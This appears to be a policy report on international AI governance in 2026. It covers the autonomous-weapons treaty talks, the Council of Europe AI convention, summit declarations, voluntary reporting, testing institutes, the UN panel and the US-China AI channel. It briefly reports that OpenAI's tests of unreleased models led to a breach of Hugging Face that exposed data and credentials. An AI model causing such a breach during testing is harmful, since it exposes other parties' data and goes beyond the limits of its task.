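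European governments disagreed among themselves. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries that wanted a protocol within a year. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, said in September that it still wanted a binding text but could accept a mixture. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules. Several close American allies were thus on the same side as Russia, so a change in Russia's position alone would not have produced a treaty.

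### Two views of the consensus rule

Critics blame the CCW's consensus rule. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whose article Løvold quotes, argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". Any state can withhold its agreement and demand something in return, even on a matter unrelated to weapons. In the dispute over observers, for example, Russia blocked the agenda of an arms conference to limit criticism of its war. Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the campaign group Future of Life Institute, said the rule had produced an "empty agreement".

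Defenders of the CCW reply that it is valuable because the major military powers attend it. India, Japan and South Korea made this argument in September. Those three governments are sceptical of a treaty or wary of moving quickly, so they have an interest in a forum where they can block a treaty. South Africa's support is more telling, because it wanted a clear negotiating mandate and still warned against moving the talks elsewhere. It feared that several competing processes would deepen the divisions between states.

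The defenders' best evidence is the agreed description of an autonomous weapon, which Russia, the United States and China all accepted. States could reuse it in a later treaty negotiated in any forum. A conference without the main developers of these weapons could have written a stricter definition, but those developers would have dismissed it more easily.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November outcome a "significant achievement", while acknowledging that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The decision leaves a treaty possible, and the successive mandates show some movement. In 2021 the experts were to work on "possible measures", in 2023 on "elements of an instrument", and now on an instrument itself. But the 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate", and the experts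 produced no prohibitions or regulations the following year. The new wording will matter only if the states that resisted a protocol in 2026 accept one in 2028, and none has given any sign that it will.

Russia and the United States worked hard to block talks on a treaty that neither would have had to ratify, and their reasons are less obvious. They may have worried about its indirect effects. India said openly in September that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies, which suggests that governments expect a treaty to damage a weapon's reputation even where the treaty has no legal force. It could also be harder to fight a war alongside allies that had ratified the treaty. If so, the veto protects a state from pressure as well as from legal duties, and a treaty made elsewhere could still create that pressure.

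### A treaty among the willing

Campaigners now want to pursue a treaty outside the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere". Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process", with the 1997 landmine treaty as one model. Willing states could call their own conference, or use the General Assembly to start one by majority vote. Either way, they could adopt a text over the objections of others.

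The founders would likely be the seven states that proposed the one-year deadline and many of the others that Stop Killer Robots counts as supporters. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey probably would too. India has warned against parallel sets of rules. France and Germany are harder to predict, because both wanted an outcome that more governments could accept. Some supporters of a treaty might also hesitate, because the new mandate runs until 2028 and a government that prefers the CCW can reasonably say it wants to see the result first. Fewer states would therefore probably join at the start than the 98 or 130 counted as supporters.

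A treaty's contents would also affect which states join. A total ban would require states to give up autonomous defences against missiles and vehicles, which few governments with dangerous neighbours would do. A two-tier treaty like the one the ICRC proposes would still allow autonomous attacks on tanks and warships, so its members would lose less. But they would still be bound by a limit that did not apply to an enemy outside the treaty, which would matter most to states that expect to fight such an enemy.

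The treaty could still affect states outside it through their dealings with members. If it banned assistance as well as use, companies in member states could no longer supply parts for prohibited weapons, and those states' troops could not help operate them in a joint campaign. The restriction on troops would matter to the United States if many of its allies joined. However, only one of the seven states behind the one-year proposal, Belgium, belongs to NATO, and some of the United States' most important military partners resisted binding rules in Geneva. Russia would face even less pressure because it depends little on the cooperation of likely members.

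Supply controls would also work less well than they do for nuclear weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. Members could make buying or building them a crime at home and restrict their own exports, but a buyer could turn to a producer outside the treaty. The treaty would most directly affect members' own armed forces and companies, many of which are not leading developers of these weapons.

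A credible plan to negotiate a treaty elsewhere might give its supporters more leverage inside the CCW. Russia, the United States and India want to keep the subject there, where they have a veto, so supporters of a treaty could offer to stay in return for a real negotiation. Panama hinted at this in September, when it proposed cutting the experts' meetings to at most five days if their next mandate was like the last one. The threat to leave works only if governments are prepared to carry it out, and in November several of the treaty's strongest supporters gave up their main demands rather than go without an agreement.

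## Which states have accepted rules on frontier AI?

No treaty dedicated to AI was in force in late October 2026. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union, has produced a binding convention on all kinds of AI, but only the EU has ratified it. The other international arrangements that cover frontier AI are political declarations, voluntary reporting schemes and forums for discussion.

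| Arrangement | Legal force | United States | China | If a member does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | binding once in force | signed, not ratified | has not signed | other parties can question it |
| AI summit declarations, 2023–2026 | none | endorsed three of four | endorsed three of four | no consequence |
| Carolina Principles | none | hosted the meeting | G20 member | no consequence |
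| Hiroshima Process reporting | none | takes part through the G7 | outside the G7 | the public can see which companies have not reported |
| Network of AI safety institutes | none | member | not a member | it misses shared tests and methods |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | none | took part at working level | took part | no consequence |

The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell AI in the EU's 27 member states. But it is EU legislation, so other states cannot join it as they could a treaty.

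### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, opened for signature in September 2024. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, including the United States, Japan and Israel but not China, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). Those eleven can sign at any time. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), a non-member state that did not help negotiate it, such as China, must wait until the treaty is in force and then needs an invitation, which requires the consent of every party.

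By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They were the EU, 15 of the Council's member states, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The Council of Europe says in a leaflet that the signatories include all G7 members, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature.

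The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The convention enters into force just over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It still needs at least four more ratifications, and at least three must come from member states because the EU is not one. Even if the last of these came in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until April 2027.

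The EU's ratification of the convention changes little inside the EU, which plans to meet its duties under it through the AI Act. Tanner and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The delay probably does not conflict with the convention, which sets no dates for particular safeguards.

### What the parties would have to do

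Parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions. They need measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and a system for identifying and reducing risks. Where a system can significantly affect human rights, people must have a way to complain and be able to get enough information to contest a decision. For example, if a public authority used AI to refuse someone a benefit, that person should be able to find out enough about the system's role to challenge the refusal.

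The convention has no separate rules for frontier AI. Its definition of an AI system covers both a simple program that ranks job applications and the most capable general-purpose model. Parties must adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm, but each decides for itself what a powerful model requires. They must require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, though the convention itself bans none.

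The vagueness was partly deliberate. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 2020 feasibility study that gave three reasons for a broad framework: detailed duties might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Stoyanova argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because human rights law can specify what they require. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and it could do the same with this one. That would put some pressure on the Council's members, but not on the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

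### The carve-outs for security, defence and research

The convention excludes national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although they are expected to follow international law and respect democratic institutions when conducting them. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the convention may be hard to enforce because its duties are so broad and full of caveats.

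A security agency that uses AI still has to respect human rights law, so "blanket exemption" is slightly too strong. But that obligation already existed, and the convention adds almost nothing in this area. No outside body decides which activities count as national security. A government that used a frontier model to monitor protesters could say it was protecting the state, and the other parties would have little basis for insisting that the convention applied. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly wanted to limit states' ability to use this exemption, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

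The AI Act has a similar gap. According to a Council decision reproduced by EU Monitor, it does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them. If a company built a model only for an intelligence service, neither the Act nor the convention would require safeguards. If the company also sold the model to hospitals, the Act could apply to those sales.

The exclusion for research matters for frontier AI because developers train and test their most capable models before anyone outside can use them. The convention does not apply to research on systems "not yet made available for use" unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's tests of unreleased models led to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which exposed internal datasets and credentials. The convention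 could apply to a test that exposes private data, but a party would first have to know that the test was risky, and often only the developer knows.

### How the treaty treats private companies

The convention's treatment of private firms matters because they build nearly all leading models. Governments must apply the convention to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

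Early drafts were stricter. According to Stoyanova, they covered AI activities by both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The negotiators removed both features in the July 2023 draft. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which accompanies the final text, says that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. As Stoyanova notes, the report also accepts voluntary measures for dealing with private companies.

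Campaign groups blamed the United States and other states outside the Council for weakening the text. Stoyanova mentions this accusation but warns that it is hard to document because the negotiating positions are confidential. If the drafters did make concessions to bring in the United States, they have so far secured its signature but not its ratification.

By October 2026, only three signatories had told the Council how they would deal with private companies. Norway said it would apply the convention's principles and duties to them. The EU will do the same through the AI Act, for companies that sell or use AI in the EU. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify them. The United States had made no declaration. If it ratified, it could argue that existing laws and voluntary agreements with developers were enough, and the convention's wording would make this hard to refute.

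A party that did nothing to implement the convention would break international law but face no fixed penalty. Each party must set up an independent national body to oversee compliance, and must report on its measures within two years of joining. The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations and help to settle disputes. The convention does not provide for inspections or create its own court, and a party can leave with a little over three months' notice. Pressure to comply would come mainly from the national oversight bodies and from other governments reading the reports. This could embarrass a government with an active press and independent courts.

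### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also issued political declarations at a series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England. The early summits focused on the dangers of frontier models. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or through misuse. Later declarations attracted more endorsements but emphasized these dangers less.

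| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | yes | no | safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | about 60 | no | yes | inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 at first | yes | yes | access to AI and its benefits |

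The most specific promises at any of the summits came from companies. At Seoul, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. OpenAI and Google had published such frameworks before the summit. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta first did so in February 2025, so the promise had some visible results. But the companies can revise their frameworks, and the commitments give the host governments no enforcement power.

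The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the Paris statement. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Governments can therefore reject a declaration for being too weak or vague as well as for being too demanding.

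A year later, the United States joined China in endorsing the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted endorsements from 88 countries and international organisations, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) later reported more than 90. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. One of these initiatives is a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. In the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments describe the charter as "voluntary and non-binding" and promise to respect national sovereignty.

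This wording helps to explain why Washington could accept the declaration. At the same summit, the American delegation warned against centralised global control of generative AI, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. The American endorsement therefore does not show that the United States had become more willing to accept international rules. Getting both powers to endorse the text was an achievement for India, which pointed out that the Paris summit had failed to reach consensus. Countries hoping for a say in decisions now made by American and Chinese companies gained less from the declaration.

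The next summit may pay more attention to law. The Swiss government announced that it will host the summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027. President Guy Parmelin wants it to focus on international law and commonly accepted rules, and urged smaller countries to "organise" so that a few major powers do not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. If the Geneva text includes firmer commitments, the United States and China may no longer be willing to endorse the same declaration.

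### The G20's Carolina Principles

The G20 is a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. On 2 September 2026, its ministers issued *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The principles call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions. The text is written on behalf of the ministers "who assembled" and does not name them, so it does not show that every member took part.

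The ministers list 24 aims, from funding basic research to speeding up permits for pilot projects. They favour applying each sector's existing rules and adding new ones only where there are gaps. They also want governments to consider the "opportunity cost" of adopting technology late. This is reasonable for, say, a medical system that could save lives, since delay also causes harm. It is less helpful for judging a frontier model whose worst failures could affect people in other countries, because the government that gains from early adoption would not bear all of the harm.

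The principles cover emerging technologies in general and do not mention AI, but the accompanying statement (G20, 2026) applies them to AI. In it, the ministers acknowledge the G20's earlier AI principles, call for secure and trustworthy systems, and say that consumers will decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. They set no common safety threshold for frontier models and no procedure for reviewing what members do.

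Members would find it difficult to break these principles, because a country with strict AI laws and a country with none could both say they were following their own policies. The text could still have some influence, since a government or company that opposes a new rule can quote its preference for existing law. The United Kingdom, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants a firmer agreement, the Manchester Compact.

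### Company reports and joint tests

The G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States but not China, has tried to get information directly from AI developers. Under its Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, it wrote a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since 2025, developers have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a common set of questions on topics such as risk assessment and security. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers.

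The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, and the new version draws on additional sources of data. Tanner and colleagues also describe efforts to get companies to use the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents, which would make reports easier to compare. If one company reported a stolen password as a security incident and another left it out, the more open company would look worse in a simple count.

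However, the companies write the reports themselves, and those that send nothing face no penalty beyond possible criticism. In July 2026, participants at the Forum for Cooperation on AI, an international policy dialogue, complained that outsiders could see little of how leading developers manage risks internally. They suggested deciding separately what companies should tell the public and what they should tell only evaluators. Companies could then give evaluators dangerous details that they have good reason not to publish, such as a method for getting around a model's safeguards.

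The G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process in the texts they adopted at their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, even though executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined them for a working lunch. They were more specific about children, calling for AI systems suited to a user's age, such as chatbots that change their language when talking to a child, and for coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Governments may find child safety easier to agree on because none of them expects a strategic advantage from chatbots that harm children.

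Government institutes that test AI models cooperate through a separate network. Nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Members have run joint tests of whether different institutes get similar results from the same model, including when it works in different languages.

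This work can be useful even without a treaty, because two governments cannot easily agree on a limit if their institutes measure a dangerous ability differently. But membership does not give the network a right to see unreleased models. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies on agreements with developers for access. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

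An American executive order of June 2026 created another route for developers to voluntarily give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether this access will contribute to CAISI's evaluations. If it does not, the US government could learn of a serious risk that CAISI, which works with foreign partners, does not know about.

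The network's members can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, but they have no joint programme with Chinese developers for testing models before release. As part of China's own effort, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology called on organisations worldwide in July 2026 to pool their resources for evaluating models. Two separate groups could develop incompatible tests, although scientists can compare published methods without their governments joining the same network.

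### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has created two bodies on AI in which every member state has some part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all five UN regional groups. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Both bodies originated in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

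The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. It stressed that governments need good evidence to regulate AI but may have to act before the evidence is clear. It found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. At that rate, the tasks would grow roughly three- to eightfold between annual reports. Between those reports, the panel also plans to publish shorter papers on child safety, the environment and how well different rules work.

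The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. This makes it easier for governments with opposing views to accept the same findings. It also lets a government praise the report without saying what it will do in response.

At the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, represented the United States and spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative stressed the need for independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. These statements did not create obligations for any state.

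The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. In these submissions, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Respondents chose to take part, so this was not a representative survey. The difference makes sense, because a government with no frontier developer can do little to make the leading models safer but can benefit quickly from better access and training. The two goals also overlap, since a regulator without technical staff cannot check a company's safety claims.

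Several participants at the July forum welcomed the Geneva meeting, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Participants doubted that the UN would produce substantial results unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

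## What have the United States and China agreed, and whom does each lead?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in at least some military decisions. None of this is in a treaty, and the two governments have published little about how it would work. Each also leads a coalition. The American-led Pax Silica deals mainly with the supply chains behind AI, while China presents its World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to spread the technology and coordinate rules for it.

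### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of these commitments in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the same affirmation in its own summary of the meeting, but the two leaders did not sign a joint document.

The commitment covers only the decision to use a weapon, not the software that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response. An officer with a few minutes to react to a computer's false alarm would still formally be in control. The two leaders also gave each other no way to check how their nuclear forces use AI.

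Thirteen months later, the United States voted against the UN resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems, and China abstained. Both governments may well still follow the Lima statement, which the votes did not withdraw. But they were evidently more willing to affirm the principle to each other than to accept it from the General Assembly, where most members have no nuclear weapons.

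### A dialogue and a channel for warnings

Officials from the two countries had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round before Biden left office. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to open a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held their first session in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

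| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | the same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | a channel for "SI incidents" | a channel for "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official could read a channel for "SI incidents" as covering only extreme cases.

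Both texts omit more important details. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That link began with a 1963 memorandum in which Washington and Moscow specified the equipment and the cable route. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November 2026 still did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

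The breach of Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests in the summer shows why the threshold matters. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly that the attack was an accident and that the US government had not ordered it. But OpenAI would first have had to tell Washington, which would then have had to decide whether the case was serious enough to share. A low threshold would produce more warnings, but each would also reveal something to a rival about the weaknesses of a leading model.

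In a piece that the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn republished, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two sides should use the November session to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It said they should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what happens if one side fails to report. This is a commentator's list, although the account cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. The item on failures to report is the most demanding, because the September texts provide for no consequences.

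A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could be as useful as the AI channel, since a drone that strays across a border would probably concern the armed forces first.

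The AI talks began inside the trade talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the main American official speaking about them. The link to trade gives the AI talks senior attention and regular meetings, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them, and in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. China has suspended security talks over other disputes before, including nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, which it halted in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable.

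It is unclear whether the session planned for November took place. When a reporter asked in October, China's foreign ministry would not give a date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn. On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes described the talks as still due on 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, and both governments could count that as the promised exchange, though it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

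### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The leaders met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he described a narrower commitment, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

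Suppose a general orders an attack and a thousand drones then choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the narrow version, because a human was involved in launching it, but break the broad version, because the drones made military decisions that no human took part in. The broad version would also call into question ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which many navies already use. If Bessent's narrow version is the accurate one, armed forces could keep the commitment without giving up any autonomous weapons.

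Trump's description was vaguer. He told NBC News that he and Xi saw some framework for AI as positive, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. (2026), citing Reuters. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which fits Bessent's account but is much more general. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

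The United States and China may still put their commitment on military AI in writing. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what China calls a "relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and the plan could include that commitment. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

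In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that regulation could hold back innovation. These positions can be reconciled with his understanding with Xi, which needs no Senate vote and sets no definitions that a court or an ally could apply to American weapons. The understanding also covers the rival whose military AI worries Washington most. A treaty would have brought more scrutiny, and China might not have joined it.

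Bessent made a similar distinction on CNBC, saying the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American companies had to keep their lead. Three days before the leaders met, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. On this view, two rivals can agree to avoid an accidental war while each tries to build the better weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union did both for decades, but they also negotiated detailed limits on particular weapons. The US understandings with China contain no such limits so far.

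### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Its founding declaration describes an AI supply chain running from minerals and energy to chips and finished systems. Analysts disagree about which part matters most. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* describes the aim as a political and material perimeter around the chip industry. In an article on India's decision to join, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the initiative was always more about AI than about chips, noting that the declaration mentions "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once. The count shows how Washington presents the initiative, but the coalition's leverage over outsiders still comes mostly from chips, because a few companies in the United States and allied countries control the hardest steps in making them.

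Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom signed with the United States at the launch. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed later, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Elcano also counts the Netherlands as a founding member, perhaps because it includes countries that took part without signing. The Dutch role matters more than most because ASML, which makes the machines used to produce chips, is a Dutch company.

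By the end of June 2026, Pax Silica had 24 signatories. Ten of them had joined that week at its second summit, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, says the grouping also includes the EU and Taiwan. At the same summit, 35 economies signed a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership that favoured policies for growth over strict regulation. Washington thus also used a supply-chain initiative to gather support for its view of AI rules.

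Ten members, the first nine signatories and India, went further in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting. They agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and promised to work together to protect them. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that keep both out of hostile hands, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. A member might, for example, look more closely at a Chinese company's bid to run a terminal that handles materials for chip factories.

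| Text | Signatories | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 economies | prefer growth to strict regulation |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 24 countries by June 2026 | cooperate on AI supply chains |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 countries | identify and protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, and enforce national rules |

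Fewer states have signed the more demanding texts, as expected given the trade-off between breadth and depth. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the ten states signed at a "Founders Retreat" and the other members may be able to join later.

Members hope for reliable access to chips and minerals, investment, and a say in how the coalition defines a trusted supplier. Japan and South Korea already make essential materials, equipment and memory chips, so they gain mainly from coordination. The UAE and Qatar want advanced American chips for their data centres, and membership may help them get these, although Washington still decides. Members' obligations are less clear, because the December declaration is non-binding and the five working groups proposed in San Francisco have yet to turn the newer promises into specific policies.

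The United States also forms other groups for particular purposes. In October 2026, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). A government can therefore work with the United States on research without taking a position on Chinese investment in its ports.

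### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered the city as its headquarters. China said the organisation should help close the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not, and coordinate rules and technical standards. A year later in Shanghai, 29 states, none of them a major Western economy, signed the agreement to establish it.

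Its legal form is more ambitious than Pax Silica's. States normally create an international organisation by ratifying a treaty that gives it a budget, a secretariat and voting rules. Members usually have to pay contributions and accept decisions about how the organisation runs. These duties would not limit what anyone may build, so a state could meet them all and still train a dangerous model or buy autonomous weapons.

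Membership could appeal to countries with no AI industry. Many governments' first priority is building their own capacity, and an organisation with that goal serves them more directly than a supply-chain coalition does. Chinese developers already publish strong models that anyone can download, so countries can get one without joining. Many lack computing power, trained staff and data in their own languages, and the value of membership will depend on how much of this China pays for.

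China would gain customers for its companies, support for its technical standards and a stronger claim to speak for developing countries. It has to balance these gains against its position that the UN should be central to AI governance. Its foreign ministry repeated that position in September 2026 and offered to continue talks with Washington, according to Xinhua. A new organisation in Shanghai could support the UN's work, but it could also compete with the UN for money and attention.

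### Can a state belong to both?

The totals of 24 and 29 do not show how many states belong to both groups. A state can legally join both, since signing Pax Silica's non-binding declaration creates no duty to stay out of a Chinese organisation. Governments that buy technology from both sides and are not committed to either by an alliance have the most reason to do so. A Gulf state could seek American chips for its data centres and Chinese help with training, and each power might offer more to keep it from moving closer to the other.

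Belonging to both groups becomes harder as the commitments become more specific. A country could easily attend meetings in both Washington and Shanghai. But if it signed the San Francisco Declaration and then let a Chinese partner use a data centre full of advanced American chips, the other signatories would probably object. The United States could respond by delaying further chip sales, whatever the declaration's legal status.

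### Rival blocs or diplomatic display?

Tanner and colleagues see a widening divide between the two powers, and much of the language used about the coalitions supports this view. Carnegie reports that some observers describe Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The San Francisco signatories called themselves "aligned partners" and wrote about keeping technology from hostile actors. When China's foreign ministry was asked about that declaration the next day, it said AI belongs to all of humanity and nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

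So far, the divide is mostly over supply and diplomacy. Neither coalition has adopted safety rules for AI models that bind its members, so the two do not impose conflicting requirements. The leaders still met four days after the San Francisco Declaration. Conflicting standards would do more harm. If each coalition required its own tests, a developer in Brazil or Kenya might have to test a model twice to sell it in both markets, and regulators would find it harder to compare the results.

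Critics of Pax Silica say it does too little. According to Bean, they object that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Bean nonetheless considers it better placed than other plurilateral efforts. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) points out that this is not the first attempt at such a coalition and asks whether it will work.

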